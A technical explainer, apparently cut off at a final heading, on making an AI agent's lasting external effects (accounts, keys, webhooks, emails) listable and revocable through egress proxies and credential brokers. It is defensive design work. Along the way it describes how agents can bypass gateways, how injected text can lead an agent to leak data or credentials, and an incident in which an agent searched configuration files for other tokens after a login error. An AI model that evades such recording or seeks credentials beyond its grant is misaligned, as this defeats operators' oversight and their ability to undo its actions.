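# Routing an AI agent's external actions through a gateway so that its effects can be listed and revoked

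## What an AI agent leaves in outside systems, and what it takes to list it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result, with little or no human input between steps. If asked how to start a newsletter, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent using the same model can start one by opening a mailing service's sign-up page, filling in the form, clicking the confirmation link and uploading the first issue. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does.

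Agents act through tool calls. A tool is an operation that the surrounding software makes available to the model, such as fetching a web page, running a command or sending an email. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the details to use with it, and the software then carries out the operation. Because the model produces only text and ordinary software makes every change, an operator can hope to put a checkpoint between the model and the systems it affects.

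Most outside services act only on requests that carry proof of who is asking. This proof is called a credential, and it can be a password, a cryptographic key or a one-time code. A token is a credential made of a long string of characters, which a service issues once and software then attaches to each request. An API key is a token for programs that use a service's application programming interface (API), which programs use in place of its web pages. Services generally accept a token from anyone who presents it, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it until the token expires or somebody cancels it.

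When an agent misbehaves or finishes its task, the operator can reset it by ending its run and discarding its memory and working environment. The memory is the text of the conversation so far and any notes the agent saved. The working environment is usually a virtual machine or a container, an isolated software environment that the operator can delete in seconds. Resetting the agent doesn't delete an account it opened at a mailing service, because that account is an entry in a database on the service's own machines. *Revisable by Design* (2026) describes the state of an agent at time t as a pair (E_t, W_t), where E_t is the agent's context and beliefs and W_t is the changes its actions have made to its surroundings. Cutting the text back to an earlier point always restores E_t, but whether anything can restore W_t depends on the actions that produced it.

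An external effect is a change that the agent causes in a system the operator does not control, such as an account, a key, a post or a sent message. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) roughly estimates how much of an agent's reach outlasts a reset. Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool it had in one session and sort them into 10 classes of effect. Of the 143 tools, 66 have effects in the six classes that survive a full reset: committing to a code repository, changing an external service, publishing, delivering a message, scheduling a future activation and starting another agent. The proportion deserves little weight because it comes from one agent reading its own tool descriptions in one session, but the six classes are a fair list of where to look for external effects.

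Some of these leftovers keep having effects after the agent is gone. A paid plan renews every month, an API key gives account access to anyone who has a copy, and a scheduled job runs every Friday whether or not the agent that set it up still exists. Agents easily start processes that continue indefinitely. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a request to monitor something that led to two endless loops, and a request to relay messages between two agents that led to a scheduled job with no end date. Resetting the agent's machine stops a loop running there, but not a job scheduled on an outside service.

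Outside accounts can also carry notes or authority from one run to the next. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the researchers restarted a coding agent every hour and told it five minutes before each restart to update its memory files, which stayed in a workspace they kept between runs. This carryover was intended and harmless. An agent with an account on a code-hosting site could do the same without anyone arranging it, because every later run that can log in can read a text file left there, and the file may contain a working key.

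The opposite problem arises when the agent's notes are lost. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how this happens when an operator rolls an agent back to an earlier state. Any payment or message the agent has sent since that state remains in the outside system, but the restored agent has no record of it and sends it again. The rollback thus erases one of the few records of effects that still exist.

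### Twelve effects from one small task

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to launch a newsletter. The agent opens three accounts, one at a newsletter service, one at a form service that collects sign-ups, and one at a code host, which stores and can run programs. It creates an API key at the newsletter service so that a script can upload issues, and another at the code host so that it can keep editing the script. At the form service it sets up a webhook, a standing instruction to notify another system whenever a certain event happens. This webhook sends each new subscriber to the newsletter service. At the code host the agent schedules a job that runs the script every Friday. It emails four neighbouring businesses from the shop's address to ask for a mention. When the script throws an error, the agent posts a public question about it on the code host. Once the newsletter works,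 the owner resets the agent, but all twelve of these external effects remain.

| What the agent left | Number | Can the owner end it? | Can the owner put the world back as it was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3 | Yes, with the login or through account recovery | Partly: each service may keep records of its own |
| API keys | 2 | Yes, by deleting them | Yes, if nobody has used them |
| Webhook | 1 | Yes, by deleting it | Yes, if it has never fired |
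| Scheduled job | 1 | Yes, by deleting it | Yes, if it has never run |
| Sent emails | 4 | No | No |
| Public post | 1 | Yes, by taking it down | No, once somebody has read or copied it |

An effect is enumerable if the operator can list it from their own records, without the agent's help. It is traceable if the operator can tie it to the agent and the task that caused it. It is revocable if the operator can end the authority or activity it created, and reversible if the operator can restore the outside world to its earlier state. The table has no column for enumerable or traceable because those depend on what somebody recorded at the time, not on the kind of effect. Revocability and reversibility depend mostly on the outside object and the service that hosts it, so better records won't make a sent email revocable.

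The definition of enumerable includes the phrase "without the agent's help" because a list meant to catch an agent's mistakes should not inherit them. If the owner asked the agent for a summary before resetting it, the summary would probably be decent but might miss an item. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore uses a trusted recorder that captures the calls the agent issues, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's description of them.

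An operator may be able to list an agent's effects without being able to trace where they came from. If the shop runs two agents that share one login, the newsletter service's settings page will show two keys but not which agent made each one or why. The owner can't revoke either key without the risk of breaking something that works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, argues that every side effect should link back to the records that justified it, so that if a record turns out to be bad, the operator has a bounded set of effects to correct. Few systems come close to this. Of the 435 works the survey coded, only 27 expose any rollback mechanism.

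An effect can be revocable even if it can't be listed. Closing the account at the code host will normally stop the scheduled job inside it, even if nobody had listed that job. This method is indiscriminate and has a drawback, shown by Waghmare and Sufi's experiments below, but it may be useful when an operator has to act quickly.

Reversal requires much more. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must be able to write it back without another person's intervention, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They point out that an audit log may meet only the first condition. The four emails fail the third on arrival, and the public post fails it once someone reads it, because Waghmare and Sufi count content delivered to outsiders as irreversible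 even if the sender can delete the stored copy. The owner can still send an apology. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a follow-up message that cancels a mistaken notification as compensation, meaning a new action that offsets the old one but leaves it in place.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents use, and in a draft labelling marked 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. When one author reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were milder, so if the draft is wrong, it probably understates the problem. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original bytes but also erased any edits someone else had made in the meantime. The shop could lose data in the same way. If forty customers have subscribed since the agent opened the newsletter account, an owner who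 deletes the account to undo the agent's work also deletes their subscriptions.

### The argument for a gateway

Companies already sell a product that promises some order here. Hayes and Downie (2026), in *Agent gateway*, an explainer for IBM, define an agent gateway as a layer between agents and the resources they use, a single control point that routes requests, manages permissions and logs activity. Their case for it is mostly about governance and cost. The case that concerns leftovers is narrower, and it has three premises:

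1. Every action by which the agent changes something outside passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway's record of that action names the outside object and the agent.
3. The operator holds a lever over each of those objects that needs no help from the agent.

If all three premises hold, the operator can list what the agent did in outside systems and revoke it in bulk. Premises 1 and 2 make the list possible, and premise 3 makes it useful.

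Read literally, premise 3 is false of the newsletter, because nobody can revoke a sent email. The conclusion has to mean that the operator can list every effect and cut off those that can still be cut off, which for the shop is eight out of twelve. The argument does not show that effects can be reversed. A gateway can intervene in the emails and the post only before they go out, and after that it can only keep a record of them.

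Security engineers call Premise 1 complete mediation, meaning that every access must go through the check. Much software lacks this property but looks similar to software that has it. *Janus* (2026) contains both kinds of path. On one, a proxy in front of the tool server holds each effect back until the checks pass, so a refused call never reaches the tool. On the other, the agent's own client requests a verdict and then carries out the action itself. If that client ignored a refusal and made a payment anyway, nothing would stop it. The log would show the refusal, and only the payment's own record would show the payment. *Janus* calls this cooperative admission, and it gives the operator a complete list for as long as the client cooperates.

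In a local test reported in *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026), 18 authorised commands produced 18 external effects when every effect had to go through a central service. When some actions could use credentials directly, eight more effects appeared that the central ledger had not authorised. Comparing the ledger with the outside service's own journal revealed all eight, but Salas had scheduled the bypasses and built the journal to be complete. If some of an agent's actions bypass the gateway, its operator may still be able to recover the list one service at a time, but only from services that keep full journals and share them, and only if the operator knows which services to ask. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes a design that relies on a gateway. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that an action which bypasses the gateway leaves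 "no direct signal" in their records, and they leave the enforcement of routing to others.

Taking tools away from an agent is no substitute for controlling the route its actions take. For each class of effect, Takashita removed from the 143-tool inventory every tool whose stated purpose included that effect, except the shell, the general-purpose tool for running commands. The agent could still produce five of the 10 classes through the shell, but it could not change an external service, publish, reach a person, start another agent or act at a future time. According to Takashita, these five need a credential that the shell did not have. All five are among the six classes that survive a reset, so in that one session, at least, controlling the credentials meant controlling nearly everything the agent could leave behind.

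In the same inventory, cutting off network access by removing the six tools listed as reaching the network closed none of the six lasting channels, because the repository, scheduler and messaging tools were listed separately. A gateway that watches only the agent's web traffic would miss anything such tools do by another route.

No routing rule can make the gateway record everything the scheduled job does. The gateway can record the call that created the job, but every Friday after that, the code host runs the script on its own machines and the newsletter service mails the subscribers, all without going through the gateway. The owner's list will therefore include the job but not the runs and mailings that follow. Premise 1 still holds, strictly speaking, because it is about the agent's actions, but a reader of the list should know that one entry may stand for a year of weekly mailings.

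Premise 2 is harder to satisfy than it looks. A typical network log for the shop would show that at 14:02 the agent's machine sent a request to the newsletter service and received a success code. That entry could refer to the new account, the new key or a page view. Naming the object requires recording the operation and the identifier that the service returned.

Naming the agent and its task is harder still when several tasks overlap. Mishra and Sharad prove that, in general, ordinary logs are not enough to identify which task an event belongs to. Their example has six events, a mix of reads and writes in a document store, a chat tool and a wiki, which come from two separate delegations to the same agent. Sorting the events by execution trace divides them one way, and assigning everything in the chat tool to one delegation and the rest to the other divides them differently. The log is the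 same in both cases, so it cannot be used afterwards to work out which division is right. The delegation's identifier therefore has to be attached when the agent acts. Mishra and Sharad have the gateway issue that identifier and bind it to an authenticated person or service, since an identifier that the agent supplies could be wrong or borrowed. They mark any event that arrives without an identifier as unbound, so that gaps in the record are visible.

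Premise 3 concerns what the owner can do once the list exists. Suppose the agent invented the password for the form service and kept the only copy in its notes, which the reset deleted. If the account's recovery address is a mailbox that the agent also opened, the owner can see from the gateway's record that the agent left one account and one webhook at the form service, but can get in only by asking customer support for help. The owner needs a way into the account that exists before the reset, so somebody has to arrange it when the agent registers.

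Revoking effects "in bulk" requires something beyond the three premises. To end the eight effects that can still be ended, the owner may have to visit eight separate settings pages at three services, and an agent that has worked for a month may leave hundreds of effects. Both keys, the webhook and the job sit inside the three accounts, so closing the accounts might end all seven effects. Whether it does depends on how each service treats keys when an account closes, and the owner must also be able to do without the accounts.

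### Careless, misled or evading

How far an operator can trust the premises depends on the kind of agent behind the gateway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system of the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads (prompt injection), or be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. The first two are equivalent for the purpose of listing effects, which leaves three kinds of agent: one that is careless, one that hostile text has misled, and one that deliberately evades control.

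A careless agent can bypass the gateway without meaning to. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens. If it had found one for an outside service, and the network had allowed a direct connection, it would have left effects that the gateway did not record. An operator can close most of that gap by keeping stray credentials out of the agent's reach, and the case for a gateway is strongest once that is done. The gateway is needed even for well-meaning agents, because blocking bad actions in advance is not enough. Anthropic's classifier, which judges each action before it runs, let through 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions.

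When hostile text misleads an agent, the list of the agent's effects remains more reliable than the ability to revoke them. The text acts on the model and does not directly affect a recorder outside it. Mishra and Sharad note that an injected action still appears under the delegation in which it ran, though their records will not show that it was injected. Revocation, however, may come too late. If the text persuades the agent to send the shop's subscriber list to a stranger through an approved service, the record will be accurate, but the stranger will already have the data. If it persuades the agent to hand over the login to an account, the stranger may change the password before the owner opens the log, and premise 3 would then fail for that account.

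If an agent deliberately evades recording, everything depends on premise 1, because the agent needs only one unrecorded path and cooperative admission gives no protection. Before the incidents that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was not then seeing misaligned models of this kind in practice. Newer designs allow for them from the start. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an adversary may control the agent from the outset and places the gateway's functions in a separate machine with hardware isolation, but its guarantees still exclude the misuse of authorised remote services. That exclusion is hard to avoid, because an agent with permission to use the code host can misuse it in many ways that look like ordinary work, and an accurate record of each operation may not reveal their combined effect.

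### The parts of a gateway

The gateway of the argument is a set of five components, each of which supports one premise or more.

- An egress proxy is a server through which all outgoing network connections must pass, and which allows, refuses and records them; premise 1 rests chiefly on it.
- A credential broker holds the secrets and attaches them to the agent's requests, so that the agent never has a key it could use elsewhere or pass on.
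- An allow-listed integration is an approved connection to one outside service, limited to named operations, which lets the record say "created key 2" where a proxy alone might show only a connection.
- An agent identity is a name and credential that belong to one agent and to no other agent or person, so that two agents at the same shop leave distinguishable traces.
- An alias is an email address for one agent or one registration that delivers to a mailbox the operator controls, which puts the password-recovery message for the form service in the owner's hands.

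## How an egress proxy puts every connection on one recorded path

Premise 1 requires every action by which the agent changes something outside to pass through the gateway. Security engineers worked out the requirements for such a checkpoint in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked rooms could not stop the feared attacker, a user who already had permission to run programs on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building shared systems around a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the user may do. An agent's operator faces a similar problem, because the agent has permission to run programs and the operator cannot know in advance which ones it will run.

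Anderson requires the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson adds that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must be just as tamper-proof and open to analysis. An operator who lets an email tool connect straight to the internet has therefore made that tool part of the gateway.

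Anderson's example of a failure was the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off even while doing the user's work. Even if the operating system counts as the checking mechanism, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to test completely. The same failure occurs when an agent is confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment for its programs) but can ask a helper program outside the sandbox to make connections for it.

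*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of complete mediation and applies it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as to normal operation. A sandbox breaks this principle if it has open network access while it installs its software, even if it loses that access when the agent starts work. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust systems that remember the result of an earlier check. A network connection can stay open for hours after a single check, so removing a host from the permitted list may not affect a connection that is already open unless the proxy also closes it.

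### One request, step by step

Suppose the shop's agent is about to create its API key at the newsletter service. It runs in a sandbox whose only network link leads to the egress proxy, so any attempt to connect directly to another machine fails. The proxy runs on a separate machine, where the agent cannot change the proxy's rules or edit its log.

The agent's software identifies the newsletter service by its host name, which must be converted to a numeric address before a connection can be made. The safest option is for the software to send the name to the proxy and let the proxy look up the address. The proxy then connects to the address it found, so the agent cannot pair an approved name with an address it chose itself. If the sandbox does its own lookups, each one also sends a message out of the sandbox, and the operator needs to record those messages too.

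The software asks the proxy to connect to a hostname on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The proxy checks the name and port against its list of allowed destinations. If it finds no match, it refuses the connection and records the refusal. These records are useful because a burst of refusals may mean that the agent is confused or that hostile text has misled it.

Nearly all web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects a browser's connection to a website, so the operator has to choose how the proxy handles it. The simpler choice is for the proxy to connect to the service and copy the encrypted bytes in both directions. The agent's software and the service agree on the encryption keys between themselves, so the proxy cannot read the data.

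The other choice is to end the encryption at the proxy. The operator creates a certificate authority, whose key signs certificates that identify websites, and configures the sandbox to trust it. The proxy then presents the agent's software with a certificate in the newsletter service's name, signed by that authority. It sets up one encrypted connection with the software and another with the real service. Between the two, the request is in plain text, so the proxy can read it, refuse it or change it. This also lets a credential broker insert a secret that the agent never holds. The proxy has to check the real service's certificate carefully, because the agent's software no longer receives it.

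Finally, the proxy forwards the request, receives the reply and completes the log entry. A careful design starts the entry before forwarding, because otherwise a crash between forwarding and logging would leave a new key at the newsletter service with no record of it in the log.

| What the log can hold | Encryption passed through | Encryption ended at the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Time, sandbox, host name and port | Yes | Yes |
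| Amount of data in each direction | Yes | Yes |
| Number of separate requests | No, since one connection can carry many | Yes |
| Full address of the page or operation | No | Yes |
| Method, such as fetch, submit or delete | No | Yes |
| Body of the request | No | Yes |
| Reply, including the new key's identifier | No | Yes |

When the proxy forwards traffic without decrypting it, even the host name is only what the agent's software supplied when it opened the connection. The proxy cannot confirm that the encrypted request is meant for the same service.

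The fuller log is also more dangerous to keep, because it can contain passwords, customers' addresses and the new API key. Anyone who steals it may be able to use the accounts it describes. An operator can reduce the danger by removing known secrets before storing the log, or by keeping only the fields that identify what changed. Some programs also reject the operator's certificate and stop working.

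A log is useful only if nobody can rewrite it undetected. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted the wisdom of relying on records of a break-in rather than preventing it, because a clever attacker can undo records stored inside the computer. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorisation gateway that makes rewriting detectable. Each log entry contains a sequence number, its own hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits or deletes an old entry, the chain no longer matches from that point on. Someone with full control of the database could recompute the entire chain, so the operator also has to save the latest hash regularly in a separate place that accepts additions but not changes. These checks cannot detect a connection that bypassed the gateway, because it leaves no entry and does not break the chain.

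### Asking for a proxy and enforcing one

An operator can tell most programs to use a proxy by changing a setting in their environment. Many programs follow the setting, but others ignore it because they don't support it or because they use a protocol other than HTTP. On an open network, the programs that ignore it connect directly and work normally, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly note that normal use does not reveal design errors that create unwanted access paths.

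A proxy that handles only the connections programs choose to send through it is the network equivalent of cooperative admission. Its log may be complete for months and then miss an important program's connections, with no visible change in the log.

A proxy is enforced when the network blocks every other route out of the sandbox. A program that ignores the proxy setting then fails with an error, so the operator learns about it the first time the program runs. The enforcement has to be outside the sandbox, because a firewall rule on the agent's own machine will stop a careless agent, but an agent with administrator rights there could remove it. The block also has to cover every protocol, since a rule for web traffic alone leaves the others open.

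An operator can test for gaps by trying to make direct connections from inside the sandbox, but a gap may remain even if every attempt fails. According to Anderson, when a "tiger team" hired to break into a computer system fails, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. The operator therefore also needs to read the network configuration and confirm that it permits only one route. This is feasible only if the configuration is short, which is why Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small matters in practice.

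Kodathala tested a voluntary gateway with two agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's loop and carry out its tool calls, and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala does not report the number of runs, so the result shows that the bypass happens but not how often. Still, the bypass is to be expected, since the built-in tools were available and could perform the action.

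### Lists of permitted hosts

Once every connection goes through the proxy, the operator has to decide which ones to allow. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend fail-safe defaults, meaning that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Network engineers call this default-deny. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer it because people notice when it is misconfigured. If the operator forgets to permit a host that the agent needs, the task fails and somebody complains. With a list of forbidden hosts, the agent can use any host the operator forgot to include without anyone complaining.

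Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, applies default-deny to agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The design blocks all incoming and outgoing traffic, with a few exceptions. Its sample policy lets the agent reach the cluster's name-lookup service, the agent gateway and one outside host, which serves the language model. Code that the agent writes runs in separate sandboxes, which typically have no outside access. If a task needs the internet, Podala Narasimha wants a proxy to inspect the connection and a person to approve it.

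The model's host is an exception. A hosted agent cannot work without it, and in the sample policy the agent connects to it directly, so the gateway does not record that traffic. The design also lets an operator put the gateway in front of the model, which is necessary for a complete log. Even then, the model's provider receives whatever the agent has read, which Podala Narasimha lists among the remaining risks.

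These rules have to use host names because outside services change their numeric addresses. The large cloud providers support host-name rules unevenly. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's version handles at most 50 addresses for each name. Microsoft's is a paid extra that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one pod (the small group of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit). Amazon's built-in network rules do not recognise host names, so an operator must install other networking software or force traffic through an egress proxy.

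A list of permitted hosts also doesn't limit what the agent does at each host. The shop's agent needs the code host to edit its script, but permitting that host also lets the agent open accounts there, create keys and post in public. An operator who decrypts traffic at the proxy can add limits on request methods. Every web request has a method: GET asks for a page, POST submits something, PUT and PATCH alter something, and DELETE removes something. The owner could permit all methods at the newsletter service, the form service and the code host, and only GET everywhere else. The agent could then read help pages on other websites but not submit ordinary sign-up forms there. The limit is imperfect because the methods are a convention, and some services change things in response to a GET.

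Host lists also greatly narrow the owner's search for leftovers. An operator who wants to compare the log with outside services' own journals, as Salas did, has to know which services to ask. If the proxy is enforced and the agent could submit forms at only three services, the owner knows where to look for nearly all the leftovers, even if the log holds only host names.

### How recent designs close the direct path

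After seeing agents go around the gateway, Kodathala proposes three defences, ranked from weakest to strongest. The first is a program that scans a runtime's configuration and reports a failure if built-in shell, file or web tools are enabled alongside the gateway. In a test, it accepted a locked-down configuration and rejected one with overlapping tools. The second is an egress-locked profile, which puts the agent on an internal network whose only route out is the gateway and gives it no access to the host machine's files. Built-in tools can still run, but they can't affect anything outside that environment without going through the gateway. The third is a credential broker, which Kodathala ranks highest because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials to use.

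That ranking makes sense for protecting existing accounts, but the egress lock may matter more for listing what an agent leaves behind. Sign-up pages don't require existing credentials, so an agent with no secrets but open network access could still register at a new service, and the broker would have no record of it.

By default, aiAuthZ returns a verdict and leaves the runtime to carry out the action, which is cooperative admission. The egress lock closes every other exit from the network, so the runtime cannot carry out an outside action itself, and the operator would need the optional mode in which the gateway forwards permitted calls.

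Kodathala's main results come from a test of the gateway's policy check. The test gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios and ran the dangerous calls they made through the check, which blocked all of them and added at most 0.03 milliseconds to each decision. These results are good evidence about the policy check, but they don't measure the egress lock, and no experiment in the paper has an agent try to leave the locked network.

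In Podala Narasimha's architecture, the agent has no direct route even to the Kubernetes control interface, through which all changes to the cluster pass. It asks tool servers behind the gateway to make changes, and those servers hold the credentials. By Anderson's rule, the tool servers are part of the checking mechanism and deserve the same scrutiny as the gateway. The control interface also checks each request again, so an agent that got around the gateway with a stolen token would still face some limits. An operator can add this second check only to systems they run. The shop's owner cannot add one to the newsletter service, so for outside services they have to rely on the route through the gateway alone. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and leaves the experiments to future work.

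*Continuity* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tests what happens when every check works but one path avoids them all. In its design, a request begins with a signed grant of authority, and each component that handles the request signs a record of what it changed. A verifier checks the whole chain and issues a single-use permit for one exact action. The component that acts on the outside world does nothing without a valid permit.

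The researchers created 32 kinds of fault in each of four settings (office email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 variations of each, for a total of 2,560 attacks. None caused a harmful effect when the full system was running. As a negative control, the researchers deliberately removed one protection, so that an action could reach the outside world by a path that did not require a permit. The harmful effect happened at once, although all the signature and permit checks on the normal path still worked. Another test used one example of each of the 128 combinations of fault and setting. Removing complete mediation, the requirement that every action pass through the checks, let 24 of these attacks through. Two other single removals also let 24 through, and none let through more.

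All of these effects were simulated, and Zheng and Yang wrote the attacks directly into the test instead of having a language model produce them. The design behaved as its logic predicts, but the test did not measure how often a real agent would find an open path.

If some kind of effect can happen by a path that does not demand a permit, an adversary can choose that path and cause the effect without one. The guarantee that every such effect has a valid permit is then false, however good the checks on the other paths are. Zheng and Yang give this argument as a proof.

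Zheng and Yang define two actions a and a′ as equivalent when Effects(a) = Effects(a′), so any action with the same effects counts as another path. An email, a web request, a browser session, a shell command and a message to another agent can all send the same customer list to the same stranger. Zheng and Yang therefore advise operators to test which effects an agent can reach instead of checking a list of tool names. An egress proxy covers many of these paths in one place, because a browser, a shell and an email program in the same sandbox all need the same network link. It doesn't cover tools that run elsewhere, such as a messaging connection on the agent vendor's servers, so each of those needs its own checkpoint.

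In the same tests, the best of six incomplete designs checked each action at a gateway and issued a permit for the exact final action, but it did not verify what happened to the action between the check and the permit. Harmful effects followed in 65.6 percent of attacks, in part because a component after the gateway could swap in a different destination and receive a valid permit for it. A log written at approval would show the original destination, so the proxy should record each request as sent.

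### What a connection log leaves out

Suppose the shop's network permits only one route out, the proxy controls that route, and the log is complete. The owner now wants to know what the agent left at the code host, where it opened an account, created an API key, scheduled the Friday job and posted a public question.

If the proxy forwarded the traffic without decrypting it, all four may appear as a single entry with the code host's name, a duration of forty minutes and a few hundred kilobytes of data. The entry could look the same if the agent had spent those forty minutes reading documentation on the same site.

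If the proxy decrypted the traffic, the owner has a log of requests with their methods and full URLs, and a submission to a registration page strongly suggests that the agent created an account. But many sites return the same success code whether they created the account or redisplayed the form with an error. The account may also become active only when the agent opens a confirmation link, which the log records as an ordinary page fetch. The response text might show whether the account exists, but every service words its responses differently, and a proxy that parses only HTTP cannot tell which wording confirms a new account.

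## How credential brokers let an agent use secrets it never holds

The shop's credential broker can add the newsletter key to each request after it leaves the sandbox, at a proxy that decrypts traffic. Instead of the key, the agent gets a placeholder credential, a string that may look like a key but that no service accepts.

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service that ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials. To steal them, an attacker only needed text that persuaded the model to read its own environment variables, the named settings that programs look up when they run. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the old restrictions. Tokens with narrower rights would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic objected that this relies on a guess about what a model can't do with a limited token,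 and models keep improving. It instead moved the tokens to where code in the container couldn't reach them.

### How a placeholder becomes a real key

Docker, whose software runs containers, offers sandboxes for agents with a broker built in. Suppose the shop's owner already has a newsletter account and a key, and wants the agent to upload issues with a script. The owner stores the key on their own computer, outside the sandbox. They also specify which hosts may receive it, which environment variable the script will read, and which request header will carry it. (A header is a labelled line that accompanies a web request, separate from the body, which holds the content.) According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a request then goes through these steps:

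1. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable contains a randomly generated placeholder.
2. The script reads the variable, puts the placeholder in the header where the newsletter service expects a key, and sends the request over HTTPS.
3. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, intercepts the request. It compares the destination with the permitted hosts and looks for the placeholder in the permitted header.
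4. If both match, the proxy looks up the real key and puts it in the placeholder's place.
5. The proxy forwards the request to the newsletter service, which receives an ordinary request with a valid key.
6. When the reply arrives, the proxy searches it for the key and masks any copy it recognises before passing the reply to the sandbox.

If the host or the header doesn't match, the proxy sends the placeholder unchanged, and the recipient gets a useless string. It does the same with unencrypted requests, because anyone along the route could otherwise read the real key.

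Docker still labels this method experimental and prefers a different one for services it has built-in support for, such as the code host GitHub. With that method, the proxy overwrites the login header of every HTTPS request to the service's hosts. The agent needs no particular placeholder, so any program in the sandbox that can reach GitHub acts with the owner's authority. Docker's built-in entry for GitHub covers six hosts, including the one for publishing snippets of text.

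Restricting the replacement to one header prevents the proxy from inserting the real key into text the agent posts. An earlier version of Docker's documentation described replacing the placeholder anywhere in a request. If the agent had copied its settings into a public question on a permitted host, the proxy would have published the real key. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the manual for a similar broker, also recommends replacing placeholders only in headers, because agents often assemble request bodies from whatever they are working on. Operators have to choose that setting, because Anthropic's broker replaces placeholders in both headers and bodies by default.

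Placeholders don't work with services that require the client to sign requests with the secret instead of sending it, because a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. For these services, OpenAI, whose agent platform has the same kind of broker, tells developers to keep the secret in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation.

### Session tokens and exchanged tokens

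A placeholder does not have to identify the agent that uses it. Docker's proxy runs on the same computer as the sandboxes and can apply a secret to just one of them. A broker that serves agents on many machines needs another way to tell the agents apart.

Infisical's *Security & Architecture* describes a broker in which every request carries a short-lived token for the agent's own identity. The proxy rejects any request without a valid token. Otherwise, it checks with Infisical's server which services that agent may use, fetches the real secrets using its own identity, and attaches the right one to the request. The agent's identity has no permission to read secrets. If hostile text causes the agent to reveal its token, a thief can use it only to send requests through the broker to services the agent could already reach. Infisical also tells operators to keep the proxy off the public internet,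 so the thief would first need access to the operator's network.

In token exchange, software sends a long-lived secret to an address that issues tokens and gets back a token that expires, often within minutes or hours. Docker's proxy does this for some registries, which store packaged software for developers to download. It sends the owner's password to the registry's login address and receives a registry token in return. A registry can name a login address on a different host, and a dishonest registry could use this to collect passwords. Docker therefore requires the owner to approve the exact host and path beforehand, except for a few built-in pairings. Token exchange can also make records clearer. Kodathala notes that the exchange standard in OAuth, a widely used system for delegating access, can put both the agent's identity and the user's into the token.

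| | Placeholder | Session token for the broker | Exchanged token given to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it work? | Only in requests that pass through the broker | Only at the broker | At the outside service itself |
| Does it identify the agent? | Only if the operator gives each agent its own | Yes, if agents do not share an identity | Only if the issuer includes the agent's identity |
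| What can a thief do with a copy? | Nothing, without access to the broker | Use the agent's services, if the thief can reach the broker | Use the service directly until the token expires |
| How does the operator end it? | Delete the broker's entry | Revoke the token or the agent's permission | Revoke it at the issuer, or wait |

The approach in the right-hand column is the weakest for listing effects, because the agent holds a credential that works without the gateway. Giving that credential a short lifetime helps less than it seems, since an hour is plenty of time to create an API key with no expiry date. The broker can close this gap by performing the exchange itself and keeping the resulting credential, so that the agent still has only a placeholder.

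### Why going around the proxy gains less

A broker supports premise 1 because the agent's programs can use the secrets only through the permitted route, even where the network block has a gap. Varlock's *Credential proxy* describes a broker that runs on a developer's machine and relies on programs to follow their proxy settings. A program that ignores those settings bypasses the proxy, but "it just won't get a working secret". If the shop's script connected directly to the newsletter service, it would send a placeholder instead of the secret, and the service would reject the upload.

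An agent that gets around the gateway could still register at a new service, but it couldn't use the owner's existing accounts, where it could do the most damage in the owner's name. In Kodathala's design, the broker replaces a placeholder with the real credential only after the gateway has authorised the call, so permission and credential come from the same place. The paper doesn't measure the broker separately, so the claim that it protects existing accounts rests on the logic of the design.

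That logic holds only if the agent can't reach the secrets. Varlock's proxy runs under the same user account as the agent, and Varlock warns that a determined agent could get the secrets from their original source. It recommends adding a sandbox, container or virtual machine for real isolation. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* says that agents never see real API keys. For calls to language models, it describes a router outside the sandbox that adds the key. But for other services, it describes placing credentials in the sandbox's environment variables during set-up, and an agent can normally read those.

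### Ending access by deleting one entry

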